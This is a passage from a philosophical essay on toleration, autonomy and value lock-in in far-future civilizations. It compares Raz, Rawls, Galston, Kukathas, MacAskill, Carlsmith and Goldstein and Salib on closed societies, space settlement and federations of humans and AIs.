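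Raz derived toleration from this ideal. If people are to choose among many good but incompatible ways of life, they must live alongside others whose choices they dislike. His essay *Autonomy, toleration, and the harm principle* (1988) emphasizes the limits of this argument, and he noted that other arguments for toleration apply to partly different cases. According to the abstract of *Freedom and Autonomy* (1986), a chapter of the book, he thought the state should use coercion only to prevent harm but could encourage good ways of life by other means.

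According to Robert George's *The Unorthodox Liberalism of Joseph Raz*, Raz also thought that autonomy is valuable only when people use it to pursue morally worthy ends. So if raking sand is worthless, freely choosing to do it has no value either, even though it harms no one. Raz could still say that we should leave the sand-rakers alone, because prison or the threat of it would interfere with everything else in their lives as well. George doubts that this rules out coercive laws against immorality on principle. A small tax on rakes, for example, would interfere very little with the rest of their lives.

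On Raz's view, a principle of toleration based on autonomy doesn't protect the closure vote, because the vote takes away options and independence from the 5% and from everyone born later. He would approve only choices that preserve A, and he would admit that this standard isn't neutral between values.

Raz's view is harder to apply to a society that has been closed for centuries. He argued that people in modern societies need autonomy to flourish because their marriages, jobs and homes depend so much on individual choice, but he accepted that people could live well in societies organized differently. If the closed society assigns everyone a spouse and a trade, its members may not need autonomy as we do. Raz also warned against breaking up existing communities that don't foster autonomy, because their members might then be unable to live well anywhere. His argument is therefore a clearer objection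 to closing a society than to the closed society that descendants eventually live in. A Razian can still object to the police who silence dissenters, since dissenters plainly want to choose.

### Rawls and a shared political basis

John Rawls thought a liberal state needed a less controversial foundation than Raz's. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), he started from the fact that free people who reason carefully still disagree about religion and morality. A government that appealed to Mill's ideal of the autonomous life to justify its laws would be taking sides in this disagreement, much as if it appealed to Catholic doctrine. Rawls therefore looked for principles that a Catholic, a utilitarian and a follower of Kant could each accept for their own reasons, an agreement he called an overlapping consensus.

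The Stanford Encyclopedia article contrasts an overlapping consensus with a modus vivendi, a truce that each side keeps only because it would lose too much by fighting. People in an overlapping consensus think its principles are morally right, so they have a reason to keep to them even after they grow strong enough to win.

Autonomy still has a place in Rawls's theory, but only in citizens' relationship with their government. A citizen can change her religion and keep all her rights. Rawls gave the example of Saul of Tarsus, who persecuted Christians until he became one on the road to Damascus. He was in many ways a different man after his conversion, but a liberal state would treat him as the same citizen. Rawls wanted schools to teach children that leaving their religion is not a crime, but not that they ought to question it.

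Rawls also acknowledged a limit to his neutrality. He thought a liberal state should not aim to favour one reasonable way of life over another, but it could not avoid affecting which ones survived. Some religions lose members when people are free to leave, and Rawls saw no way to build a society in which every way of life would flourish.

Rawls would refuse to recognize the closure. He held that citizens' agreements to give up their basic liberties have no legal force, even if they made them willingly. The 95% would not find this persuasive, since he was writing for people who already want to live with others on fair terms. He would call a doctrine unreasonable if its followers used the state to silence everybody else. Given the unwilling 5%, that seems right, and it does not depend on thinking that an autonomous life is best.

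It is less clear what Rawls could say to descendants who all agree, because his theory is a response to disagreement. He thought that a large society could keep everyone faithful to a single doctrine only by oppression, so he would be suspicious of their unanimity. That generalization is plausible for human beings but may not hold for every kind of descendant. A population of copies of a single mind might agree about nearly everything without being oppressed.

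The test for whether a consensus is genuine also relies on autonomy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia article, the consensus makes institutions legitimate only if citizens have enough information and freedom to reject it. This condition is close to A, and the 95% would object to it for the same reason. The article also reports doubts that people with very different beliefs could accept such values as more than a truce unless they thought them objectively true. So Rawls made the commitment to autonomy smaller and easier to share, but did not eliminate it.

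### Diversity and conscience

The American political theorist William Galston complains that liberals who promote autonomy leave less room for people who live by faith or tradition. In "Two Concepts of Liberalism" (1995), he distinguishes two liberal traditions. Liberals in the Enlightenment tradition prize self-examination, while those in the older tradition, which grew out of the Reformation, try to let people with deep differences live together. Galston prefers the older tradition and, in a passage quoted by Mulligan, defends a "robust though rebuttable presumption" in favour of letting individuals and groups live as they see fit.

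This is a more promising basis for tolerating strange descendants, since they can benefit from it without caring about autonomy. But Galston also insists that members of a group must be free to leave, which he says requires that they know about alternatives, can assess them, haven't been brainwashed, and are capable of living elsewhere. The closure fails because it bans departure. Anyone who met all of Galston's conditions would also have a good deal of autonomy, so he is closer to the liberals he criticizes than he first appears.

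A closed civilization might make the universe more varied while making its own population more uniform. Mulligan compares two societies. The people of Homogenousburg are free to live as they like but all happen to live in the same way. The people of Diversityville live in a thousand different ways, but a new government outlaws one troublesome religious minority. Mulligan thinks Homogenousburg is more just, because diversity has no value in itself and what matters is that people may choose differently. If he is right, descendants who all voluntarily rake sand have done nothing wrong, and the 95% cannot defend the closure by calling it a contribution to variety.

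Mulligan hopes to be neutral between ways of life without being neutral between governments. A monk can devote his life to religion, but Mulligan can't imagine a life devoted to "negative liberty", or freedom from interference. He concludes that liberty belongs to the rules under which people pursue their ends and is not one of those ends. The British philosopher John Gray disagrees. He thinks a government that restricts religion and keeps people safe from crime may be no worse than one that allows religious freedom but leaves them in danger, because nobody can rank safety and liberty.

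Mulligan's distinction works well for a monk, who can pray whatever his neighbours do, but less well for believers who think God commands a whole people to worship together, since they cannot live that way unless everyone takes part. Mulligan replies that a plan of life may not include imposing one's will on others. This is a good reason to side with the 5%, but it is a moral judgment that the 95% don't share.

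Kukathas takes conscience as his starting point. Cohen notes that Kukathas made toleration central in some of his work and freedom of conscience pre-eminent in *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003). People have a strong interest in not having to do what they believe is wrong, even if they have never examined their beliefs. A farmer who has never doubted his religion would suffer if somebody forced him to break its rules.

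Herr describes women in an Egyptian mosque movement, studied by the anthropologist Saba Mahmood, who fit this idea better than they fit most theories of autonomy. They organize religious lessons for one another and try to cultivate modesty, patience and fear of God. Herr argues that theories built around self-government cannot make sense of these women's efforts, because the women's ideal is to perfect their moral capacity. Yet their larger movement also depends on persuasion. Its leaders in the Muslim Brotherhood gave up violence in the 1970s, hoping that educated Egyptians would come to accept Islamic government from conviction. So people may care a great deal whether a belief is sincere and uncoerced even if they have little interest in autonomy.

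A wider range of descendants might therefore respect conscience. Doing so would protect the 5% in the closure case, who would otherwise have to keep quiet about what they think is a terrible wrong. But it would do little for Generation 2 if their teachers have persuaded them that dissent is wicked. Kukathas would have no objection to their situation until some child's conscience began to disagree. By then the law would forbid her to say so and, without the freedom to leave that Kukathas defends, to go anywhere else. A civilization that could design its children's consciences might prevent such disagreement entirely, and a theory that protects only the conscience people actually have would then treat the result of conditioning as a choice.

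### Keeping a way to correct mistakes

Even people who don't value autonomy could value the ability to revise their choices, because they may be wrong about morality and revising their values gives them a chance to correct their errors. This extends the argument from our own fallibility to our descendants, who can also be mistaken. For example, a monastic order that wants only to serve God should worry that it has misread scripture, and should want somebody to be able to point this out.

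An invented example shows what the argument depends on. Suppose a civilization is 90% confident that its values are right. Its future will be worth 100 if it lives by the right values and 20 if it lives by the wrong ones. If it permanently closes itself to changing its values, its future is worth 92 on average. If it stays open, it has a 50% chance of correcting its values if they are wrong and a 5% chance of mistakenly abandoning them if they are right. Its future is then worth 92.4 on average, slightly more than if it closes itself.

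At 95% confidence, the closed future is worth 96 and the open one 94.2, so closure is better. The two are equal at just under 91% confidence. The result depends even more on whether people who change their values tend to improve them. If the civilization had a 50% chance of losing the right values and the same chance of correcting the wrong ones, an open future would be worth only 60, and closure would look better to anyone more than 50% confident. If Hanson is right that argument seldom changes values, uncertainty is a weak reason to keep values open to revision.

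The comparison also depends on whose confidence we use. Outsiders might think there is only a 10% chance that the 95% are right. On that estimate, the closed future is worth 28 and the open one 63.6. But outsiders who rely on it are judging the majority's values by their content, so they have given up neutrality at a different step. To persuade the majority, outsiders would have to show that it is overconfident by its own standards. They could point out that many earlier societies were just as confident and disagreed with one another, so most of them must have been wrong about something.

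Descendants might answer that their values are just what they care about and cannot be true or false, so there is no error in them to correct. Even then, they could be wrong about the facts or come to regret closing the question. That would give them some reason to keep it open, though a weaker one than if their values could be false.

The argument may also protect less than A. If the only purpose is to correct mistakes, a small council could study every forbidden book and change the law when it found good reason to, while everyone else stayed silent. The usual objection is that rulers are slow to notice mistakes that hurt only their subjects. That is a strong practical reason to let the subjects speak, but it would no longer apply if a civilization found another reliable way to detect its errors.

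William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord argue in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020) that people who are unsure which moral theory is correct should generally weigh the theories by how likely they are, much as they would weigh uncertain facts. By this reasoning, someone who thinks autonomy is only 30% likely to matter for its own sake could still refuse to abolish it. If it does matter, the loss may be permanent, while keeping it may require giving up fairly little.

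Believers can use the same reasoning to argue for closure. If there is even a small chance that doubt leads to eternal suffering, the expected harm of letting people doubt could be larger than any loss of autonomy. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord recognize that very high stakes under an unlikely theory can dominate the calculation, and there is no generally accepted way to prevent this. The uncertainty argument is probably the best one to offer descendants who don't value autonomy, because many religions and philosophies accept that people make mistakes. But it supports revisability only when the expected harms favour it, and it doesn't give anyone a right to it.

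### Toleration without neutrality

Carlsmith acknowledges that his ethic of boundaries favors some values over others, and he denies that liberalism is a "neutral arbiter". He says we probably have to draw on specific human values to decide what to tolerate. He also doesn't expect most intelligent beings to arrive at the same ethics. A being that saw nothing special in consent or ownership might understand everything he says about boundaries and still be unmoved.

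One could try to be more neutral than Carlsmith by adopting preference utilitarianism, which gives weight to everyone's preferences, whatever they are. This may appeal to people who don't want to impose their own will on the world. Carlsmith thinks it fails, partly because it has to count the preferences of sadists. In the cruelty case, we would have to weigh the citizens' wish to keep their victims in pain against the victims' wish to be free of it. Few people who value toleration want to be that neutral. Preference utilitarianism also isn't neutral between all values, since someone who thinks God's commands matter more than anyone's preferences will reject it.

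Doing nothing isn't neutral either. If outsiders leave the closed society alone, the 95% get their way and the 5% do not.

Because respect for self-determination is not neutral between values, we cannot defend toleration by arguing that we should respect whatever people choose because we have no standard for judging it. We can still defend toleration from a moral commitment, as we should expect if, as Forst holds, toleration depends on values from outside the concept. A person who lets her neighbour worship as he likes because she cares about his freedom has a good reason to do so, even if he does not care about freedom himself.

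If we give up neutrality and insist on autonomy because we value it, others can fairly ask why we may not also insist on love, beauty or the right religion. Part of the answer is that autonomy leaves people much else to decide. A society that protects dissent can be religious, frivolous, austere or devoted to making paperclips. Carlsmith also observes that the more differences in values we treat as grounds for coercion, the more we ask for either violence or uniformity. Someone who insisted on love and beauty as well would have to coerce many more people, including some who had harmed nobody.

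A position can also be neutral within limits. Mulligan compares his own to his view of art. He has no theory of what makes a picture good, but he is sure that his drawing of a robot in a top hat is not. Someone can likewise have no opinion about whether prayer or science makes a better life and still be sure that silencing people for life is wrong. The analogy shows that someone can set a limit and still be open-minded about everything inside it. It doesn't prove that the limit is in the right place, and Gray would put it elsewhere.

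Valuing autonomy also doesn't commit us to making people use it. Suppose the sand-rakers in the harmless case rake because their grandparents did, and have never considered stopping, though they could. We might not be able to endorse their values on procedural grounds, since they never really chose them. But we can still leave them alone, because respect for their boundaries doesn't depend on how they came to rake sand.

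The 95% would still complain that we have given them no reason they accept. If the uncertainty argument does not persuade them, they may be right. But they have the same problem with the 5%, who do not share their faith in the closed order and will have to live under it anyway.

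## What may an earlier generation do to enforce the limits?

Someone who is sure that the cruelty case and the closure case are both intolerable still has to decide what she may do to prevent them. She will probably die long before any such civilization exists, so she can act only through what she leaves behind, such as arguments, laws, treaties or armed machines. Some of these would coerce people who have not yet done anything wrong much more than others would.

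### From condemnation to force

The table arranges seven responses roughly from the mildest to the most severe.

| Response | Whom it coerces | Can later people undo it? | How sure one must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condemn | Nobody | Yes, by ignoring it | An honest, considered opinion is enough |
| Persuade | Nobody, if listeners can also hear critics | Usually, though slowly if the listeners are children | Sure enough to defend the view in open debate |
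| Withhold help | Nobody, unless people cannot live without the help | Usually, by offering the help later | A reasonable suspicion of serious wrongdoing |
| Decline to create | Nobody | Yes, if somebody can still create them later | A reasonable fear that they would suffer badly or hurt others |
| Entrench rights | Majorities who want to violate those rights | Only with difficulty | Very sure, with support from people who agree on little else |
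| Restrict settlement | Settlers, most of whom have harmed nobody | Yes, though the chance to settle some places may have passed | Strong evidence of a grave danger that milder rules cannot prevent |
| Authorise force | Wrongdoers and anybody living near them | No, once people have died | Almost certain that there are victims and that force would help them |

The order can change with the details. Cutting off power to a colony that depends on it is worse than delaying a launch by a year.

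A rough calculation helps explain the last column. Suppose a response does an amount of good B if a suspicion is right and an amount of harm C if it is wrong. On average, it does more good than harm only if the probability that the suspicion is right is above C/(B + C). If stopping an innocent colony would do nine times as much harm as stopping a cruel one would do good, outsiders would have to be more than 90% sure. The formula lets enough expected good outweigh any harm to innocent people, so anyone who believes innocent people have rights will ask for more certainty than this. The formula also becomes dangerous when people imagine an enormous disaster, because a large enough B would justify acting on almost any suspicion.

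An earlier generation can condemn its descendants in advance and still show considerable humility. Stein, in *What We Owe to the Future, William MacAskill*, reports MacAskill's view that we should not assert our own judgments on future generations, who will probably understand more than we do. If we write a book arguing that torture is wrong, they remain free to read it and disagree.

People can decline to create certain descendants without coercing anyone, as long as they decide only for themselves. For example, a laboratory may refuse to build minds that enjoy hurting others. But a law that bans other laboratories from building such minds coerces their researchers, so it needs the kind of evidence that would justify other criminal laws.

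An earlier generation could authorise force by writing a charter that permits later people to intervene in cases like Walzer's exceptions for massacre and enslavement, or by building an automated fleet that attacks whenever certain conditions hold. The charter leaves the decision to people who can examine the evidence and decide against a war. The fleet would act on its builders' guesses about a civilization they had never seen, and perhaps nobody could call it off. The builders could hardly be sure enough of those guesses to justify such a fleet.

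### Whom would shaping values wrong?

Descendants might object that nobody had the right to shape their values before they were born. Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) describes a difficulty for this objection that he called the non-identity problem. Each of us grew from a particular egg and sperm, so if our parents had conceived a child a few months later, it would have been somebody else. Large social changes affect who meets whom and when they have children. Parfit asked how many of us could claim that we would have been born even if nobody had invented railways or cars.

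A programme to shape a whole society's values would have similar effects, which suggests this argument:

1. An act wrongs somebody only if it leaves her worse off than she would otherwise have been.
2. After a few centuries, nobody alive would have existed without the programme.
3. If these people's lives are worth living, the programme has not left them worse off.

Therefore the programme does not wrong them.

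This would excuse a generation that designed its schools to make tolerance last. But it would also excuse the 95% in the closure case, because people born centuries after the vote would not have existed without it.

One response is to reject the first step. The philosopher Gregory Kavka imagined a couple who accept $50,000 to conceive a child and hand him over as a slave. The child's life is worth living, and he would never have existed without the deal, but he can still complain that nobody had a right to sell him. People born under the closure could similarly complain that nobody had a right to give away their freedom to dissent and leave.

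Parfit answered this problem differently. He compared two medical programmes. One treats a disease in pregnant women so that their children will not be disabled. The other advises women with a temporary condition to wait two months before conceiving, so that they will have different children without the disability. If both programmes prevent the same number of disabilities, he thought them equally worthwhile, even though only the first helps particular children. On this view, we can object to the closure because the people born under it have worse lives than other people would have had in their place. But we must then decide whether a contented believer in a closed society has a worse life than a restless voter in an open one, and the believer may disagree with our answer.

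The problem does not arise when an act has no effect on who is born. Scott Alexander's *Book Review* of *What We Owe the Future* retells a story in which someone drops a bottle, leaves the broken glass, and returns ten years later to see a child cut herself on it. It would be absurd for him to feel relieved on learning that she is only eight and so was not yet born when he dropped it. The glass presumably did not affect her conception, so it made her worse off.

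Force also harms people who would otherwise have gone on living. If an automated fleet attacks colonists, they have a complaint against anyone who could have switched it off, regardless of how the colonists came to exist. So the non-identity problem may make it easier to defend influencing descendants before they are born, but it doesn't help justify attacking them afterwards.

### The lock-in paradox

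The case for entrenching rights is that descendants may lose the power to choose if nobody protects it. A video script on the EA Forum, based on MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* (2022), lists three ways in which one set of values could become permanent: a world government, the settlement of space and powerful AI. As a historical example, it describes how the state of Qin conquered the rest of China in 221 BC and suppressed rival schools of thought. The Qin dynasty fell 15 years later. Confucianism then became the favoured ideology, and every dynasty embraced it until 1912. Neither period of dominance was permanent, though the second lasted about two thousand years.

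In passages that Hanson quotes in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, MacAskill argues that leaving everything alone would not prevent lock-in. Cultural evolution would then determine the future, and the ideologies whose followers had the most military power and the will to eliminate their rivals would suppress the rest. He concludes that some institutions and ideas must be fixed to prevent a worse lock-in (the lock-in paradox).

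MacAskill's proposals vary widely in how much they would coerce people. According to Reason's *What We Owe the Future Is Liberalism*, he favours free speech, fairly free migration and charter cities, which could try out different laws. But Hanson quotes him suggesting international rules to stop any one country from becoming too populous, much as antitrust law stops a company from dominating a market. Governments can respect free speech by leaving people alone, but to limit population they might have to control how many children people have or whether foreigners may move in.

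The lock-in paradox resembles Popper's paradox of tolerance, because if a society leaves every question open, people who oppose that openness may end it. Godfrey-Smith (2026) describes a "hierarchical model" of tolerance that he developed with Ben Kerr, initially to deal with Popper's problem. The model's separation of levels also helps with the lock-in paradox. People can leave open almost every question about how to live while closing the question of whether anybody may silence those who disagree. They can therefore fix a few rules to keep others changeable without contradicting themselves.

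The remedies for the two paradoxes affect different people. Popper wanted to use force only once opponents refused to argue, whereas an entrenched rule restricts people before they have done anything. Whether that is acceptable depends on how severely the rule restricts them, and a limit on how many children they may have would restrict them far more than a right to dissent that they don't want. Hanson also warns that a central power strong enough to limit competition between nations could itself freeze values.

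Schliesser (2023), in *On What We Owe the Future, part 6*, complains that MacAskill and his movement presume to legislate for humanity without authorisation from living or future people. But nobody can get future people's consent for anything, including leaving everything to chance. If their consent were necessary, it would be wrong to do anything that affected them.

Schliesser's other objection is better. MacAskill hopes that "open-minded, ecumenical, and morally exploratory" values will guide the future, but Schliesser argues that a real commitment to pluralism means tolerating people who are close-minded and don't want to take moral risks. He takes from Kukathas the idea that being forced to take part in what one finds repugnant is a terrible fate. This is a good reason to entrench protections for people instead of entrenching particular attitudes. A constitution can guarantee a monk's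 right to leave his monastery without requiring the monks to be open-minded. Schliesser had argued in *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) that anyone who values cultural variety should think about the institutions that prevent empires. Dividing power among many governments is one way to keep values open to change without telling anyone what to value.

### Should settlers wait?

Restricting settlement would be harder on people than entrenching rights, because it would stop even settlers who had no wish to harm anyone. In *Why we should think twice about colonizing space* (2018), Torres concluded that spreading through the universe could make humanity's annihilation more likely. Torres defended the conclusion at greater length in the journal *Futures*, and the philosopher John Danaher sets out that argument in *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018).

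It starts from Hobbes's view that people without a common government fight over resources, out of fear and for reputation. Danaher reconstructs it like this:

1. We can be sure of avoiding a catastrophic war between space colonies only if some institution can keep order among them.
2. No institution will be able to do this.

Therefore, if we colonize space, we cannot rule out a catastrophic war.

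Torres gives three reasons for the second step. Colonists in different environments would evolve or redesign themselves into different species, which might have different emotions and be unable to understand one another. The colonies would be too far apart to share a government or communicate easily. Their weapons might be so destructive that threats of retaliation would no longer keep the peace. One colony might decide to end all suffering by killing everything that can suffer. Torres judges policies by their worst possible outcome, and so writes of delaying settlement that "the longer the delay, the better".

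Danaher replies that this shows only that such a war is possible. He thinks distance might make peace more likely, because colonies that share no resources and rarely communicate have little to fight about, and he asks why he should care what neighbours 200 light years away are doing. He adds that people who take drastic action against remote possibilities are the ones who might attack another colony first. If they imagine a large enough disaster, almost any suspicion can seem to justify force.

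The astronomer Milan Ćirković replied to Torres in 2019 with *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*. His most important objection is that Torres's argument hardly depends on space. If descendants can redesign themselves, they will also become much more varied on Earth, where they would be closer together and could attack one another more easily. Anyone who wants to prevent space settlement because variety leads to war therefore has the same reason to suppress variety on Earth. Ćirković calls this "an argument against diversity as such" and says that humanity's worst atrocities came from attempts to impose uniformity.

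Torres has a partial answer. A government can keep the peace among very different people on one planet, so Torres objects only to variety without a common authority. But this answer works only if distance makes war more likely, and Danaher and Ćirković have good reasons to doubt that it does.

Ćirković is less convincing when he argues that descendants who have left biological evolution behind will probably be peaceful. He thinks aggression is a product of natural selection, but admits that different goals and ideologies could also cause conflict. The past century's wars over ideology suggest that these causes are significant.

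He also points out that Torres treats very different kinds of settlement alike. A message takes minutes to reach Mars, years to reach the nearest stars and millennia to cross the galaxy. Torres's argument is weakest for Mars, where colonists could easily negotiate with Earth, but a ban on settlement would affect Mars first.

If an illiberal society is easier to tolerate when dissenters can leave and live elsewhere, then a ban would also make such societies harder to tolerate, because it would close off new places to live. According to Reason, MacAskill worries that the norms and laws of the first settlers might determine who can use other worlds long afterwards. That worry could justify a shorter delay. A few years spent agreeing on rules would impose much less on would-be settlers than an indefinite wait. Tomasik's bargain, in which settlers go ahead but accept safeguards against suffering,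 would impose less still.

### Competing with locusts

While criticizing Torres, Ćirković remarks that a being that wanted to maximize the number of spaceships would easily defeat one that wanted to maximize paperclips, and would fill the universe with its values. He means this to reassure us that absurd values will die out. But the same process might also eliminate love and beauty, because valuing them doesn't help a being build more spaceships either.

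In a 2025 talk called *Can goodness compete?*, Carlsmith examines the danger that some values may give those who hold them an advantage. He distinguishes this from competition that leaves everyone worse off, such as an arms race. That problem is easier because the rivals would all prefer smaller arsenals, so they have a reason to negotiate.

The "strategy-stealing assumption", a term Carlsmith takes from the AI researcher Paul Christiano, is that people with good values can always compete on equal terms by copying how their rivals gain resources. For example, a utilitarian competing with an AI whose goal is to make paperclips could copy everything the AI does to gain resources, then use them to create happiness instead.

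He then imagines beings with "locust-like" values, who want only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. When they reach a galaxy, they might burn almost all of it to travel to the next one 1% faster. Neither the utilitarian nor the paperclip maker can copy this without destroying what he came for. Those two could agree to slow down, because each loses resources in the race. But the locusts lose nothing they care about, so an agreement to stop the waste would only take away what they want. They might accept a different bargain, such as better engines in return for leaving some galaxies alone, but that would make them more dangerous to everyone else.

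Other values might bring smaller advantages. A group willing to lie, or to exploit suffering workers, could do things that a decent group would refuse to. A group that did not care whether its successors shared its values could avoid the effort of preserving them. Carlsmith also mentions that people who act without much reflection might win a race, even if they would regret their actions after thinking about them.

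He allows that a universe of locusts might have some value, because locusts would need intelligence to build spaceships and defeat rivals, and intelligent beings that understand themselves may turn out to be conscious. He compares it to nature today, whose value people already disagree about. But he thinks a universe of locusts could be very bad, so he does not want to leave competition unrestricted.

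Controlling locust-like values might require banning the creation of beings who hold them, or limiting settlement, reproduction, technology and weapons. Carlsmith finds this frightening, and compares it to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children because of a prophecy that they would overthrow him. People who ask for strong control usually imagine the version they favour, and may get tyranny or stagnation instead. He still concludes that the best futures would probably need a good deal of control over such values.

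One commenter on Carlsmith's talk thought it about 80% likely that defence in space would be easier than attack. On that view, leaving the locusts alone would lose about 20% of the future's value on average. Ćirković gives some support for this optimism. Attackers would have to carry their forces across enormous distances, defenders could destroy whatever the attackers wanted to steal, and the galaxy has billions of undefended stars. He calculates that scattering the stars of the Milky Way would take more energy than 3,000 suns would release if all their mass were converted into energy.

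However, easy defence would protect only the places that people already hold. Suppose locusts reach 30% of the available galaxies first, even when defence is easier. With the commenter's 80% chance that defence is easier, we would lose 30% of the galaxies in four fifths of cases and all of them in the rest, an average loss of 44%. But we may have to accept some of that loss. If boundaries don't entitle us to attack harmless paperclip enthusiasts who settle empty galaxies before us, they don't obviously entitle us to attack locusts who do the same.

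If outsiders could not defeat a well-defended planet, its defences would also protect torturers. Outsiders could not rescue the million victims in the cruelty case, however sure they were that the victims existed. Anything an earlier generation did to prevent the cruelty would therefore have to take effect before the planet could defend itself.

A member of Carlsmith's audience suggested allowing every kind of value except the locusts'. Carlsmith agreed that this would help if only a few kinds of value were dangerous. A law against building locusts would restrict the people who wanted to build them, which is a much smaller use of power than supervising everybody's values.

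### Markets, votes and a loose federation

Goldstein and Salib defend markets and democracy. They compare people who think the far future may need radical new arrangements to Karl Marx, who saw real problems in early industrial capitalism and concluded that only a revolutionary change could solve them. They argue that markets and democratic governments instead adapted in ways nobody could have planned.

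Goldstein and Salib's defence of markets starts from the economist Friedrich Hayek's point that people reveal much of their useful knowledge only when they choose among goods at various prices. A clever AI planner might process information better than any government, but it would still need people's choices to find out what they want. Goldstein and Salib also expect trade to continue between civilizations with very different goals. One might be better at making engines and the other at building computers, so both could gain from exchanging what they know.

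They are less worried than MacAskill that the first settlers will keep control of space forever. Competition and antitrust law ended the dominance of Rockefeller's Standard Oil. But Standard Oil operated under a government strong enough to break it up, and the first company to reach another star might have no such government over it.

They think the case for democracy gets stronger in one respect. Voters can remove a government that is doing badly without knowing the best policy, and this matters more when the future is uncertain and rulers may live for thousands of years. A leading argument that AI could cause lock-in, they note, depends on one institution having unchallenged military and economic power. No such institution has ever existed, and elections, rights and divided government make it harder for one to arise. History is limited evidence here, because past rulers could not rely on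 AI to replace disloyal soldiers, but it is a good reason to keep power divided.

Goldstein and Salib imagine a vast civilization of humans and AIs arranged in federated levels, where wider levels have fewer requirements. A planet might have detailed laws about schools and property, while an agreement among thousands of star systems might require little more than peaceful relations. The sand-rakers in the harmless case could fit in easily. This arrangement would need much less central power than a world state, which matters if Hanson is right to fear one.

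### Viatopia and the long reflection

Goldstein and Salib describe two rival proposals as "faint-heartedly liberal" because they sound liberal but might require illiberal policies in practice. MacAskill defends the first in *Viatopia* (2026), published by Forethought. He would aim for a viatopia, an intermediate state from which society could steer itself towards something wonderful. He prefers this to aiming for a fixed ideal society, because we don't know what the best one looks like, and to fixing obvious problems one by one, which might miss larger dangers. *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, a summary of an interview, compares viatopia to the US Constitutional Convention, which fixed a way of making decisions and left the outcome open.

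MacAskill's formal definition requires a viatopia to be worth, on average, at least half as much as a guarantee of the best feasible future. Goldstein and Salib compare an illiberal takeover with a liberal society, and only the takeover has any chance of reaching this threshold. They worry that a supporter of viatopia might therefore prefer the takeover. They also ask what such a supporter would say if the liberal society were certain to achieve only 15% of the possible value, which is still more than the takeover would achieve on average. Goldstein and Salib would choose the liberal society even then. MacAskill could probably agree, because describing a good destination does not commit him to taking any gamble that might reach it.

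The second proposal is the long reflection, which Ord and MacAskill have supported. Humanity would first make itself safe from catastrophe and then debate what a good future would be, perhaps for centuries, before doing anything irreversible such as locking in values or settling other star systems. Goldstein and Salib object that liberal societies keep changing. At 3% growth a year, an economy becomes more than 360 times larger in 200 years. Somebody may have to stop that growth, and perhaps also AI development and space travel, to give people time to think before such changes happen.

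If Reason describes his book correctly, MacAskill cannot want to stop growth, because he compares civilization to a climber on a cliff who will tire and fall if he stops climbing. A better version of the long reflection would let the economy grow and delay only a few irreversible steps. That would be much less illiberal, but a ban on interstellar settlement would still coerce would-be settlers for centuries, and somebody would have to decide when the reflection was over.

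Goldstein and Salib also consider letting a superintelligent AI do the reflecting, since it might complete millions of years of thought in an hour. Requiring everyone to obey its conclusions would be illiberal, but if it could only argue for them in public, it might fail to persuade people. Limiting it to public argument still seems clearly better, and any reformer takes the same risk.

### Could the federation protect beings without a vote?

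Goldstein and Salib's arguments for democracy work best for beings who can vote. They use a theory in which leaders stay in power by spending money on the people whose support they need. When a leader needs the support of millions, it is cheaper to provide things that benefit everybody, such as roads and research, than to bribe each supporter. In the cruelty case, however, a leader needs the support of just over 5 billion of the 10 billion citizens and does not need the victims' support. Under this theory, he has no reason to help the victims unless the citizens care about them.

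Democracy's ability to correct mistakes has the same weakness. Voters can remove a government when things go badly, but the citizens in the cruelty case are content, so they would see no reason to remove theirs.

Votes would help the outnumbered victims even less if the victims were digital minds, because their owners might design them to vote as instructed. Goldstein and Salib say people could make AI voters cheaply and use them to buy elections. They suggest excluding AIs that merely serve a particular person, limiting the total share of AI votes, or requiring new AIs to have varied opinions or basic liberal values. These rules would protect elections, but owners could still mistreat their AIs. Goldstein and Salib say the right rules depend partly on whether AIs have wellbeing that matters, which they leave open.

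They also mention a more useful device, putting some decisions beyond the reach of ordinary majorities, as the US Bill of Rights does. Protection from torture could be one of the few rules that apply across the whole federation. It would have to cover any being that can suffer and allow others to bring a complaint on the victim's behalf, since a chicken or a mind on a private computer cannot go to court. Guardians like the animal representatives Cochrane proposes could do this.

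Without such a rule, a loose federation might strengthen the abusers. The US Constitution of 1787 left slavery to the states but required free states to return people who had escaped. It also counted three-fifths of the enslaved population when allocating seats in Congress, which gave extra power to the states that enslaved them. Beings without a vote can therefore be worse off when others claim to represent them.

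Enforcement would remain difficult. Inspectors might need decades to reach another star, and a planet that abused its digital minds could hide them when the inspectors arrived. If defence is easier than attack, the federation might be unable to force its way in. But it could still stop trading with the planet, refuse to send it settlers or new technology, and decline to return anybody who escaped.
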